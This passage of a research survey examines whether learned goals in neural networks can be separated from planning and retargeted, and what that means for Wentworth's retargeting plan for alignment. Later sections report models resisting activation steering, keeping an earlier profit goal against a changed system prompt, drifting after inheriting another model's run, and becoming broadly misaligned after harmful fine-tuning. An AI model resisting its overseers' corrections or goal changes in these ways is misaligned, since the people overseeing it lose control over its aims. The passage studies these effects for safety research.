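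Locations have been the easiest goals to swap. Mini and colleagues sent the mouse toward another square by changing one number. Changing the kind of object an agent pursues took a long search for the right constant in Heist and further training for each new goal in Craftax. The Go programs are the only case in which anyone has replaced the way a system values outcomes, and programmers had written that valuation into the search.

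The likely reason, as suggested for Sokoban, is that activations have to represent what changes between episodes, while training can build anything constant into the weights. The rhyming models also fit this pattern, because the sound they have to match changes with every first line.

No case is rated "shown" for generality or completeness, partly because these properties were often not tested. Ten of the table's 14 untested entries are in those two columns. But in all four cases with evidence on completeness, something in the system still favoured the old target in at least some situations.

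### The argument for general-purpose search

The main argument for expecting separable goals comes from johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. Such a process is retargetable by definition, so johnswentworth has to show that training would produce one.

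A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, rather than listing whole routes and comparing them. Each of these subproblems is another search with a different endpoint. A planner that can only search for Seattle can't solve them, so even a system with a single final goal has a use for a retargetable planner, one that accepts any endpoint.

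Efficient search also needs rules of thumb, which could tie the planner to one goal. johnswentworth replies that these rules tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday. A planner can also generate rules by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to any square is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to the real distance. The planner can use this method for any destination, although it has to recalculate the distances for each one.

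The last step is that training favours compact solutions. If a policy needs few parameters, the others can vary without affecting it, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. This is why the number of goals would matter. In a maze with 100 open squares, a list of instructions like corridor agent A's needs 99 entries for each goal. Suppose a general planner takes up as much room as 500 entries. Lists for five goals would be slightly smaller, at 495 entries, but lists for six would be larger, at 594.

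Most of the game-playing agents also faced a new layout in every episode. A list of moves for one maze is useless in the next, so varied layouts favour planning even when the goal never changes. The Sokoban network seems to have learned to plan for this reason. Bush and colleagues saw it form plans in levels with extra boxes and target squares, and even in levels where the agent was missing. But varied layouts don't explain why a network would keep its goal separate from its planning, because a planner with its goal built in can be at least as compact as one with a goal slot.

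Ivan Vendrov disputed the claim about compactness in a comment under the post. Training commonly penalizes large weights, but small weights are not the same as a short description. Vendrov also argued that if large networks had learned compact policies, people should be able to train copies of GPT-3 with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. In practice, Vendrov said in 2022, performance dropped sharply once the number of parameters was cut by about half. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that having half of the parameters free to vary would already be a lot. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be related, but the exchange did not settle the question.

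Vendrov also objects that a network can apply one search process to many subproblems only if it can run the same weights repeatedly. A recurrent network can do this, but a transformer passes through its layers just once for each token. The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, since they can work on subproblems one at a time in the text.

### Evolving circuits under changing goals

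Kashtan and Alon (2005) tested whether changing goals produce separate parts. They evolved small logic circuits by mutating them at random and keeping those that performed best. One goal was to compute (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*). The other had the same two XOR subproblems but combined their answers with OR instead of AND.

The circuits became tangled when the goal stayed fixed. When the researchers switched between two goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate module for each subproblem and needed only a little rewiring to adapt to the other goal.

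The circuits' inputs did not indicate which goal applied, so mutations had to rewire the circuits after each switch. If trained networks behave similarly, training them on changing goals should make them easy to redirect with small weight changes. The result gives less reason to expect a goal slot in the activations, because a network would need one only if it had to infer its current goal from the input.

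Later work weakened the case that changing goals are the main cause of modularity. Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed that modules can evolve because connections use resources, even if the goal never changes. Later simulations with changing goals produced modular networks under a range of settings, but not all. The goals also have to keep changing often to maintain the modules, so changing goals don't explain modules that serve a constant need, such as the genes that divide a fruit fly's body into segments. However, some evidence from bacteria supports the role of changing goals, since the metabolic networks of bacteria from changing environments are usually more modular than those of bacteria from stable ones.

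It is unclear how far any of this applies to the nine cases. Gradient-based training adjusts all of a network's weights at once, whereas evolution selects among random mutations, and these circuits were tiny even compared with the mouse's network.

### Why training might fuse goals with planning

Shard theory starts from the idea that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. A child who reaches for a bright red disk and tastes a lollipop becomes more likely to reach for the next red disk. If crying has brought lollipops within reach, the child also learns to cry. *Shard Theory*, an overview, uses the term "shard" for a learned computation that steers behaviour when particular situations activate it. On this view, an agent trained by reward would have many drives, each tied to the situations in which it led to reward, and would not store its goal in any single place.

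Goals and planning could still be partly separate under shard theory. In its account of people, shards compete by "bidding" for plans and can share one planner and one model of the world. An experimenter might therefore redirect the agent by strengthening one shard, while the others kept their influence in the situations that activate them. So shard theory mainly predicts that such redirection would be incomplete.

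Another reason to expect fusion is that shortcuts built for one goal save computation. Most of these networks must choose a move within a fixed number of layers, which leaves little room for a slow, general search. The caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in the chess network may be a shortcut of this kind. It takes little computation and is a useful guide for a player who wants to win, but it could mislead one who wants something else.

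The Sokoban case suggests that both sides are right about different parts of a network. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend paths, and these could serve many goals, which fits johnswentworth's argument. But the weights that start paths at the target squares serve only the original goal.

### Does variety of goals explain the table?

If training on varied goals separates goals from planning, the networks trained on the most varied goals should be the easiest to retarget. The cases at the extremes fit this prediction. Goal-conditioned policies are trained on many goals and are easy to retarget, while the Sokoban and chess networks were trained on a single objective that nobody has swapped for another.

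The mouse allows a comparison within one network, so differences in architecture or size can't explain the result. The cheese's location varied during training, but what earned the reward did not, and researchers have been able to change only the location the network heads for. This fits the variety explanation, although a network that only had to detect the cheese would also represent its location.

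However, related mouse networks trained with cheese in the top-right 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. Mini and colleagues ran their regression on the other 13 networks and found that every one was less likely to go for cheese far from the top-right corner, including the network trained with cheese across a 15 × 15 region. Varying the cheese's location more in training made the mouse seek cheese more widely but did not remove the influence of the corner.

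Of these cases, Craftax fits worst. *Searching for Goals* found little sign of separable goals there, even though the environment's many achievements and shared skills made it look like a good place for them to develop.

One explanation is that Craftax's objective never changed. All the rewards applied in every episode, and the agent's surroundings and inventory usually made clear what to do next. The agent never faced the same situation with a different goal, so it had no need to store the goal separately. On this view, even an agent with many goals would learn to store the current one separately only if it varied independently of the situation.

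This narrower explanation fits more of the cases in the table. Heist had four targets, but their order never changed. The simulated robot arm saw each layout of cubes with three different targets, and it followed a changed goal input most of the time. The robot that gripped a roller is a particularly good example because the same model showed both results. It followed a moved target well only from the posture that its training had paired with many targets.

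Still, the explanation was adjusted to fit Craftax after the result was known, so it needs a new test. The grid agent is also a problem for it, because patching single layers never redirected the model, even though language models are trained on a huge variety of tasks and the goal square varied from grid to grid. Redundant copies of the goal or a poor choice of layers could explain this.

Shard theory better explains the behavior that remains after a goal is swapped. It predicts that the mouse will have two drives whose strengths depend on the maze, and the researchers who ran the maze experiments were looking for shards and thought they had found them. The grid agent's attraction to useless keys and the piecemeal planning of language models also fit the theory. It offers less explanation of why the Sokoban network builds long, connected routes, or why a goal-conditioned policy follows a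 changed input. The two accounts are compatible. Independent variation may determine whether a network develops a place where a goal can be written, and old drives may determine how much influence the new goal has.

### Other differences between the cases

The cases differ in many ways besides the variety of their goals, including architecture. The mouse result may be due as much to the network's convolutional architecture, which makes locations easy to find and edit, as to its training. Planning seems to depend less on design, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in an agent that plays MiniPacman.

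*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* suggests that agents with one goal and agents with several may represent their targets differently, because the mouse had channels for cheese while the Heist agent shared its channels among targets. But the two networks also differed in depth and in how they were trained. Most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of that agent's network, and the details of individual channels changed during training.

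Network size varies even more, from 1.29 million parameters in a Sokoban network to 70 billion in the largest open model studied for rhyming. Larger language models planned rhymes better, so differences in size could hide an effect of varied training or be mistaken for one.

Researchers also used different edits in different networks. Nobody has grafted fine-tuned weights into the mouse network, for instance, so the table can't show whether the Craftax result is due to the network or the method. The same edit can also work better in one layer of a network than in another. In Sokoban, the edit that sent a box by a longer route worked 56 per cent of the time in the first layer and 81 per cent in the third.

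Finally, researchers tend to choose tasks where success is easy to see, such as reaching a square or ending on a given word. The table has few goals that are hard to describe or locate, which probably makes goals look more separable than they generally are.

### Training one network with one goal or many

A controlled experiment could use the mouse's network and mazes, with four kinds of object placed at random throughout each maze. The image would always include a coloured border. Researchers would train several copies of the network under each of three reward schemes:

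- **One goal:** only cheese earns a reward, and the border colour means nothing.
- **Many goals at once:** all four objects earn a reward in every episode, and the border again means nothing.
- **Changing goals:** only one object earns a reward in each episode, and the border colour indicates which.

The researchers would then try the same edit on every network. They could freeze the weights and train a single vector, added at one layer, to make the agent seek a chosen object. Patching from a run with another goal would not work, because the networks trained on one goal provide no such runs. The researchers would train on the same small set of mazes for every network and test the result in new mazes. One vector is too small to contain a method for solving mazes, so success would have to rely on the network's existing skill.

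The old target should stay in the test mazes to show whether the agent still heads for it. The researchers should also block the route partway to check that the agent replans toward the new object. The most informative test would use a fifth object that none of the networks was ever rewarded for reaching, because with a familiar object the edit could succeed in the changing-goals networks just by imitating a border colour.

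If goals separate from planning only when they vary independently of the situation, the edit should work much better in the changing-goals networks than in the other two groups. If having several goals is enough, the edit should also work well in the networks rewarded for all four objects. Shard theory predicts that agents will still tend to go to the old target in mazes that resemble those where reaching it was rewarded. The argument from subproblems implies some success even in the one-goal networks, though a fair test would need mazes with locked doors, which give the agent subgoals to plan for. If all three groups responded alike, architecture would be a better explanation than training.

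A partial version of this test could use the 15 existing mouse networks and would take less work. Writing the same false cheese locations into all of them would show whether training on more varied locations makes the location easier to swap. It could not show whether anything can make the mouse seek something other than cheese.

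## Retargeting a model's goals as an alignment strategy

The nine cases bear on a specific plan for making AI systems safe. In 2022 John Wentworth, who posts online as johnswentworth, argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that people with good enough tools for reading networks could align an AI in three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the aim people want it to have, such as doing what the user intends.
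2. Find its internal search process, which works out how to reach a goal.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it looks for ways to achieve that concept.

In corridor agent B, the third step would mean writing a new cell number into the slot.

The plan assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth supports this with the argument from subproblems. The plan also assumes that the AI has a usable concept for the intended aim. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds trained on the same world will form much the same concepts.

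Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) illustrates the hypothesis with a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion soon grows until nobody can predict where a given molecule will be. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box stay the same. Any mind trying to predict the gas's later state would use these quantities, because nothing else about the gas's earlier state helps.

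It is much less clear that human values work like this. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so they might not be natural concepts for an AI with a different design. The post still names retargeting as the plan, but nearly all the research it reports is about abstraction, and it says that how networks represent natural concepts is still a wide-open question.

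### What retargeting would solve

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right aim for an AI. It fails when, for example, a chatbot flatters people because its developers rewarded answers that users liked. Inner alignment means getting the AI to pursue the aim that its training rewarded. The mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner is an example of inner alignment failing.

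Wentworth argued that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since people would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced it. The outer alignment problem would remain. Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values".

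Retargeting would solve the inner problem only if the edit were complete, and none of the nine cases has fully shown completeness.

### Shah's objections and Wentworth's replies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the plan in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Shah considered retargeting a useful baseline but preferred more complicated schemes, partly because they can use partial information from weak interpretability tools, while retargeting cannot. In one such scheme, two AIs debate each other. Even if a debater could show only which of its opponent's neurons were active, it could still warn that the opponent was thinking about making pathogens.

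Shah also doubted that the systems that matter would run a retargetable search. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing how the model chooses among them may achieve little. KataGo has a mild form of this problem, because changing the score weight does not change which moves its network proposes.

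Wentworth answered that search need not mean trying everything, and gave the route-finding algorithm A* as an example. Shah replied that A* supports the objection, because anyone who changes its goal must also change its heuristic, the rule of thumb that guides the search. A* gives each place it could examine next a score,

*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps taken to get there and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the steps remaining. It examines the place with the lowest score first.

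Suppose A* starts in cell 3 of the corridor, and someone changes its goal from cell 5 to cell 1 but keeps the old estimates. Cell 4 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and cell 2 scores 1 + 3 = 4, so A* examines cells 4 and 5 before it turns back. With new estimates, cell 2 scores 2 and A* goes straight to cell 1. The old estimates waste only two steps here, but in a large maze they could waste most of the search, and A* might return a route that isn't the shortest.

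Wentworth answered that a system can generate new heuristics for any goal by relaxing the problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance as a heuristic.

Shah then described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have in mind. In the first, the whole system is a search with a single final goal. Training would strongly favor filling it with heuristics that serve only that goal. The second uses search as a subroutine, and another part of the system chooses subgoals for the search. Aligning the second system would mean aligning the part that chooses the subgoals, and it was not clear that retargeting the search would do this.

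Wentworth meant roughly the second kind, but expected the search to produce many of the subgoals itself by breaking problems into smaller ones. Shah asked what people would then reset. They might replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed goal, but if the AI still worked well after that, Shah asked why training hadn't already done the same, with "reward" as the fixed goal.

Wentworth replied that only the outermost call needs a new goal. A call is one run of the search, and it can start other calls to handle subproblems. In the route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, someone would change the destination to Denver and let the program choose the stops along the way. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But Shah still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with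 search playing a minor part.

The outermost-call reply identifies what to reset, but it only partly answers Shah's question about training. Subproblems explain why training would keep the inner calls flexible, but not why it would store the outermost goal where someone could change it, since that goal may never vary. The Sokoban network fits this pattern because it has reusable path-growing weights and a fixed objective.

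The two also disagreed about retargeting adult humans. Shah doubted that anyone could do it easily, even with full access to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. Wentworth pointed out that people already take on arbitrary tasks, and listed some from one person's job, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

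A later critic of the plan distinguished short-term tasks from lasting values. The critic argued that, with enough neuroscience, someone might edit a person to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but the person's habits, principles and other drives would eventually take over again. If this is right, the fact that language models can be given many kinds of tasks is weak evidence that they have one place where someone could set a lasting goal.

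### Competition from specialised systems

The commenter who imagined retargeting Stockfish raised a different worry, that a retargetable AI might lose to specialised ones. The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed rather than add a little to it, and compared random sorting with quicksort. A program that sorts ten cards by shuffling them until they are in order needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

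Wentworth replied that highly specialised AIs would not be general enough to pose most of the danger. The commenter answered that general systems can still be much better at some things than others, as humans are better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. An AI trained to do well on measurable tasks might be far less effective at promoting human values, even if it understood them.

Another participant accepted this but expected less competition. If people could retarget all the important AIs, those AIs might serve human values inefficiently but well enough. The objection therefore matters most if some developers let their systems keep pursuing easier goals.

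One suggestion for avoiding the competitive disadvantage of swapping goals is to read an AI's target during training. If the target was wrong, developers could stop and train again with different settings until the AI learned the right one. Its heuristics would then develop around the intended goal from the start. This makes reading a target more valuable than the maze and Sokoban experiments suggest. But the target developers read would have to be the one the AI acts on. Several language models, for example, store a rhyme at the line break but hardly use it.

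### The pointer resolution problem

The pointer resolution problem is that even a complete edit can aim an AI at a vague concept. A network learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of "what the user intends" may be good enough for ordinary requests but undefined for unusual ones.

An 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. The question concerns something real, such as whether animals can suffer, but "soul" is not quite the right concept for it. As the altruist learned more, this one question could become several, with different answers.

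A retargeted AI could be in the same position. It might behave well for a while, then learn finer distinctions that its original concept did not make, after which its goal could mean any of several things. The edit gives the AI no information about which one people wanted, and testing it on the day of the edit would not reveal the problem.

One proposed remedy is to retarget the AI at every step of training, so that it refines its concept of the aim as it becomes more capable. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* also predicted that people would retarget repeatedly during training, but their reason would be to avoid having a misaligned AI before they made the edit. The remedy requires developers to specify the aim well themselves, and training on a poor specification carries its own risks.

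### What entanglement would do to the plan

A goal can be entangled with the rest of a network in several ways, and each would damage the plan differently.

| Kind of entanglement | Effect on retargeting | Sign that it is present | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the goal | The old aim survives the edit | Changing the real target works better than the edit | Maze mouse |
| Shortcuts built for the old goal | Competence drops | The system does worse than one trained for the new goal | Chess network playing Horde |
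| Separate weights for each goal | People can set only familiar aims | Each new goal needs its own training | Craftax agent |
| A goal assembled from context | The edit does not last | The old aim returns, even while the edit is active | Llama-3.3-70B under steering |

Mini and colleagues found signs of surviving copies of the original goal by moving the real cheese. If a model's original goal exists only in its weights, developers have no such object to move and would have to search for situations in which the old goal reappears.

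A loss of competence is easier to notice. The chess network's rating dropped when it played Horde, which hints at how much competence a retargeted model might lose, although nobody had retargeted that network. Developers who saw such a drop would probably train the system further, which could change its goal again.

If a model uses separate weights to pursue each goal, retargeting could fail because nobody has trained the model to pursue the goal people want. *Searching for Goals* expects language models to have broad knowledge of goals, but that may not remove this limit, because a model can have a concept of a goal without any machinery for pursuing it. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about accepting correction might still have no weights that make it accept correction.

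In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give an example of an edit whose effect does not always last. They asked models to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them toward an unrelated topic at every token. In 3.8 per cent of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after going wrong, started again and gave a better answer, although the steering was still active. Four smaller models did this less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, there were no such restarts in 7,892 trials.

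The model's own text seems to trigger much of this self-correction. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could compare the opening with it. Having recent on-topic text to continue explained only about half of the improvement after a correction, so something else also helped the model stay on topic. The researchers steered the model toward a topic rather than a goal, but a model could resist an edited goal in the same way if the old goal remained in the context.

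### Other ways to change a model's aims

Developers can separate the goal deliberately instead of relying on training to do it. They can make the goal an input, as in goal-conditioned policies, or control where the network learns each behaviour, as in gradient routing. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that retargeting would also work if programmers built the search process themselves and could mark concepts in the AI's model of the world as good or bad. The programmers would still have to decide which concepts to mark, and keep the AI safe until it had learned those concepts.

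In language models, the closest equivalent to a goal input is the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the system prompt works when the goal changes partway through a task. It used a stock-trading simulation introduced in an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025). A model traded for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions, and observed ten more steps. They counted the new goal as adopted if, on average, more than about 80 per cent of the model's money was in stocks that served it.

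The GPT and Gemini models tested switched goals reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. The record of earlier trades was still in the context, and for some models it seems to have outweighed the new instructions.

Models could also pick up a goal from another model's record. Under pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps. But several of them drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Some of these failed to sell the old stocks even though they identified the correct goal. All the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

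*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. No steering method made a model express a chosen concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or weaker performance on other tasks. Stronger steering generally increased both the concept's expression and the side effects. The models only had to express concepts, not pursue goals, so the study is better evidence of how steering harms competence than of how it affects goals.

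Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects do not depend on the current context, but Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that fine-tuned models keep the machinery for their earlier behaviour. One explanation is the elasticity account, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises. On this account, pretraining influences the model more than alignment training does because it uses far more data, so alignment is easier to reverse than to achieve.

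Reversing fine-tuning does not restore the original model exactly either. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on film reviews and then training it in the opposite direction until its behaviour scored the same as at the start. In one run, the average log-probability per token on the original fine-tuning data was −3.000 before any training and −2.874 after 1,024 steps of fine-tuning and the reversal. Tokens in that data therefore remained about 13 per cent more likely on average (e^0.126 ≈ 1.13). A test of behaviour alone would have missed this small change.

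Different values may also need different methods. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 language models 150,000 questions and scored the answers on ten dimensions from a psychological theory of values. They found that prompts or written reasoning could shift some dimensions, while others required changes to the weights. If these answers reflect a model's aims, a single edit is unlikely to reset all of them. But a model's survey answers may differ from what it pursues when it acts.

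Prompting is the easiest of these methods and can express almost any goal, but earlier context can override it. Fine-tuning lasts longer but leaves earlier mechanisms in place. No study here shows that any method completely replaces a language model's aims, so retargeting would be useful even if imperfect, as long as it left less of the old aim in place than fine-tuning does. Nobody has tested that directly.

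### Who gets to reset the goal

Developers have good reason to want a goal they can change, since they may have specified it badly, the AI may have learned the wrong one, or their own wishes may change after release. But anyone who has the weights can also edit a goal slot, whether they stole the weights or downloaded them after a public release. An edit that preserves the AI's competence would also be useful to someone with harmful intentions.

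Entanglement offers limited protection against misuse, because people with access to the weights can already fine-tune them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing how pretraining text portrays AI could make models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The change affected the models' default behavior, but all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow harmful datasets, such as risky financial advice, and no version of the pretraining consistently helped. Separability would therefore mainly make misuse easier, by replacing a training run with a small edit.

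Making a model resist changes has the opposite drawback. McKenzie and colleagues note that resistance to steering could protect a model from attackers but also interfere with edits meant to make it safer, because the model can't distinguish those edits from attacks. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the share of responses containing a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that hold firmly to their goals may be harder to correct. To let only authorised people reset a goal, a developer would have to control access to the weights and activations, because separability doesn't limit who can reset it.
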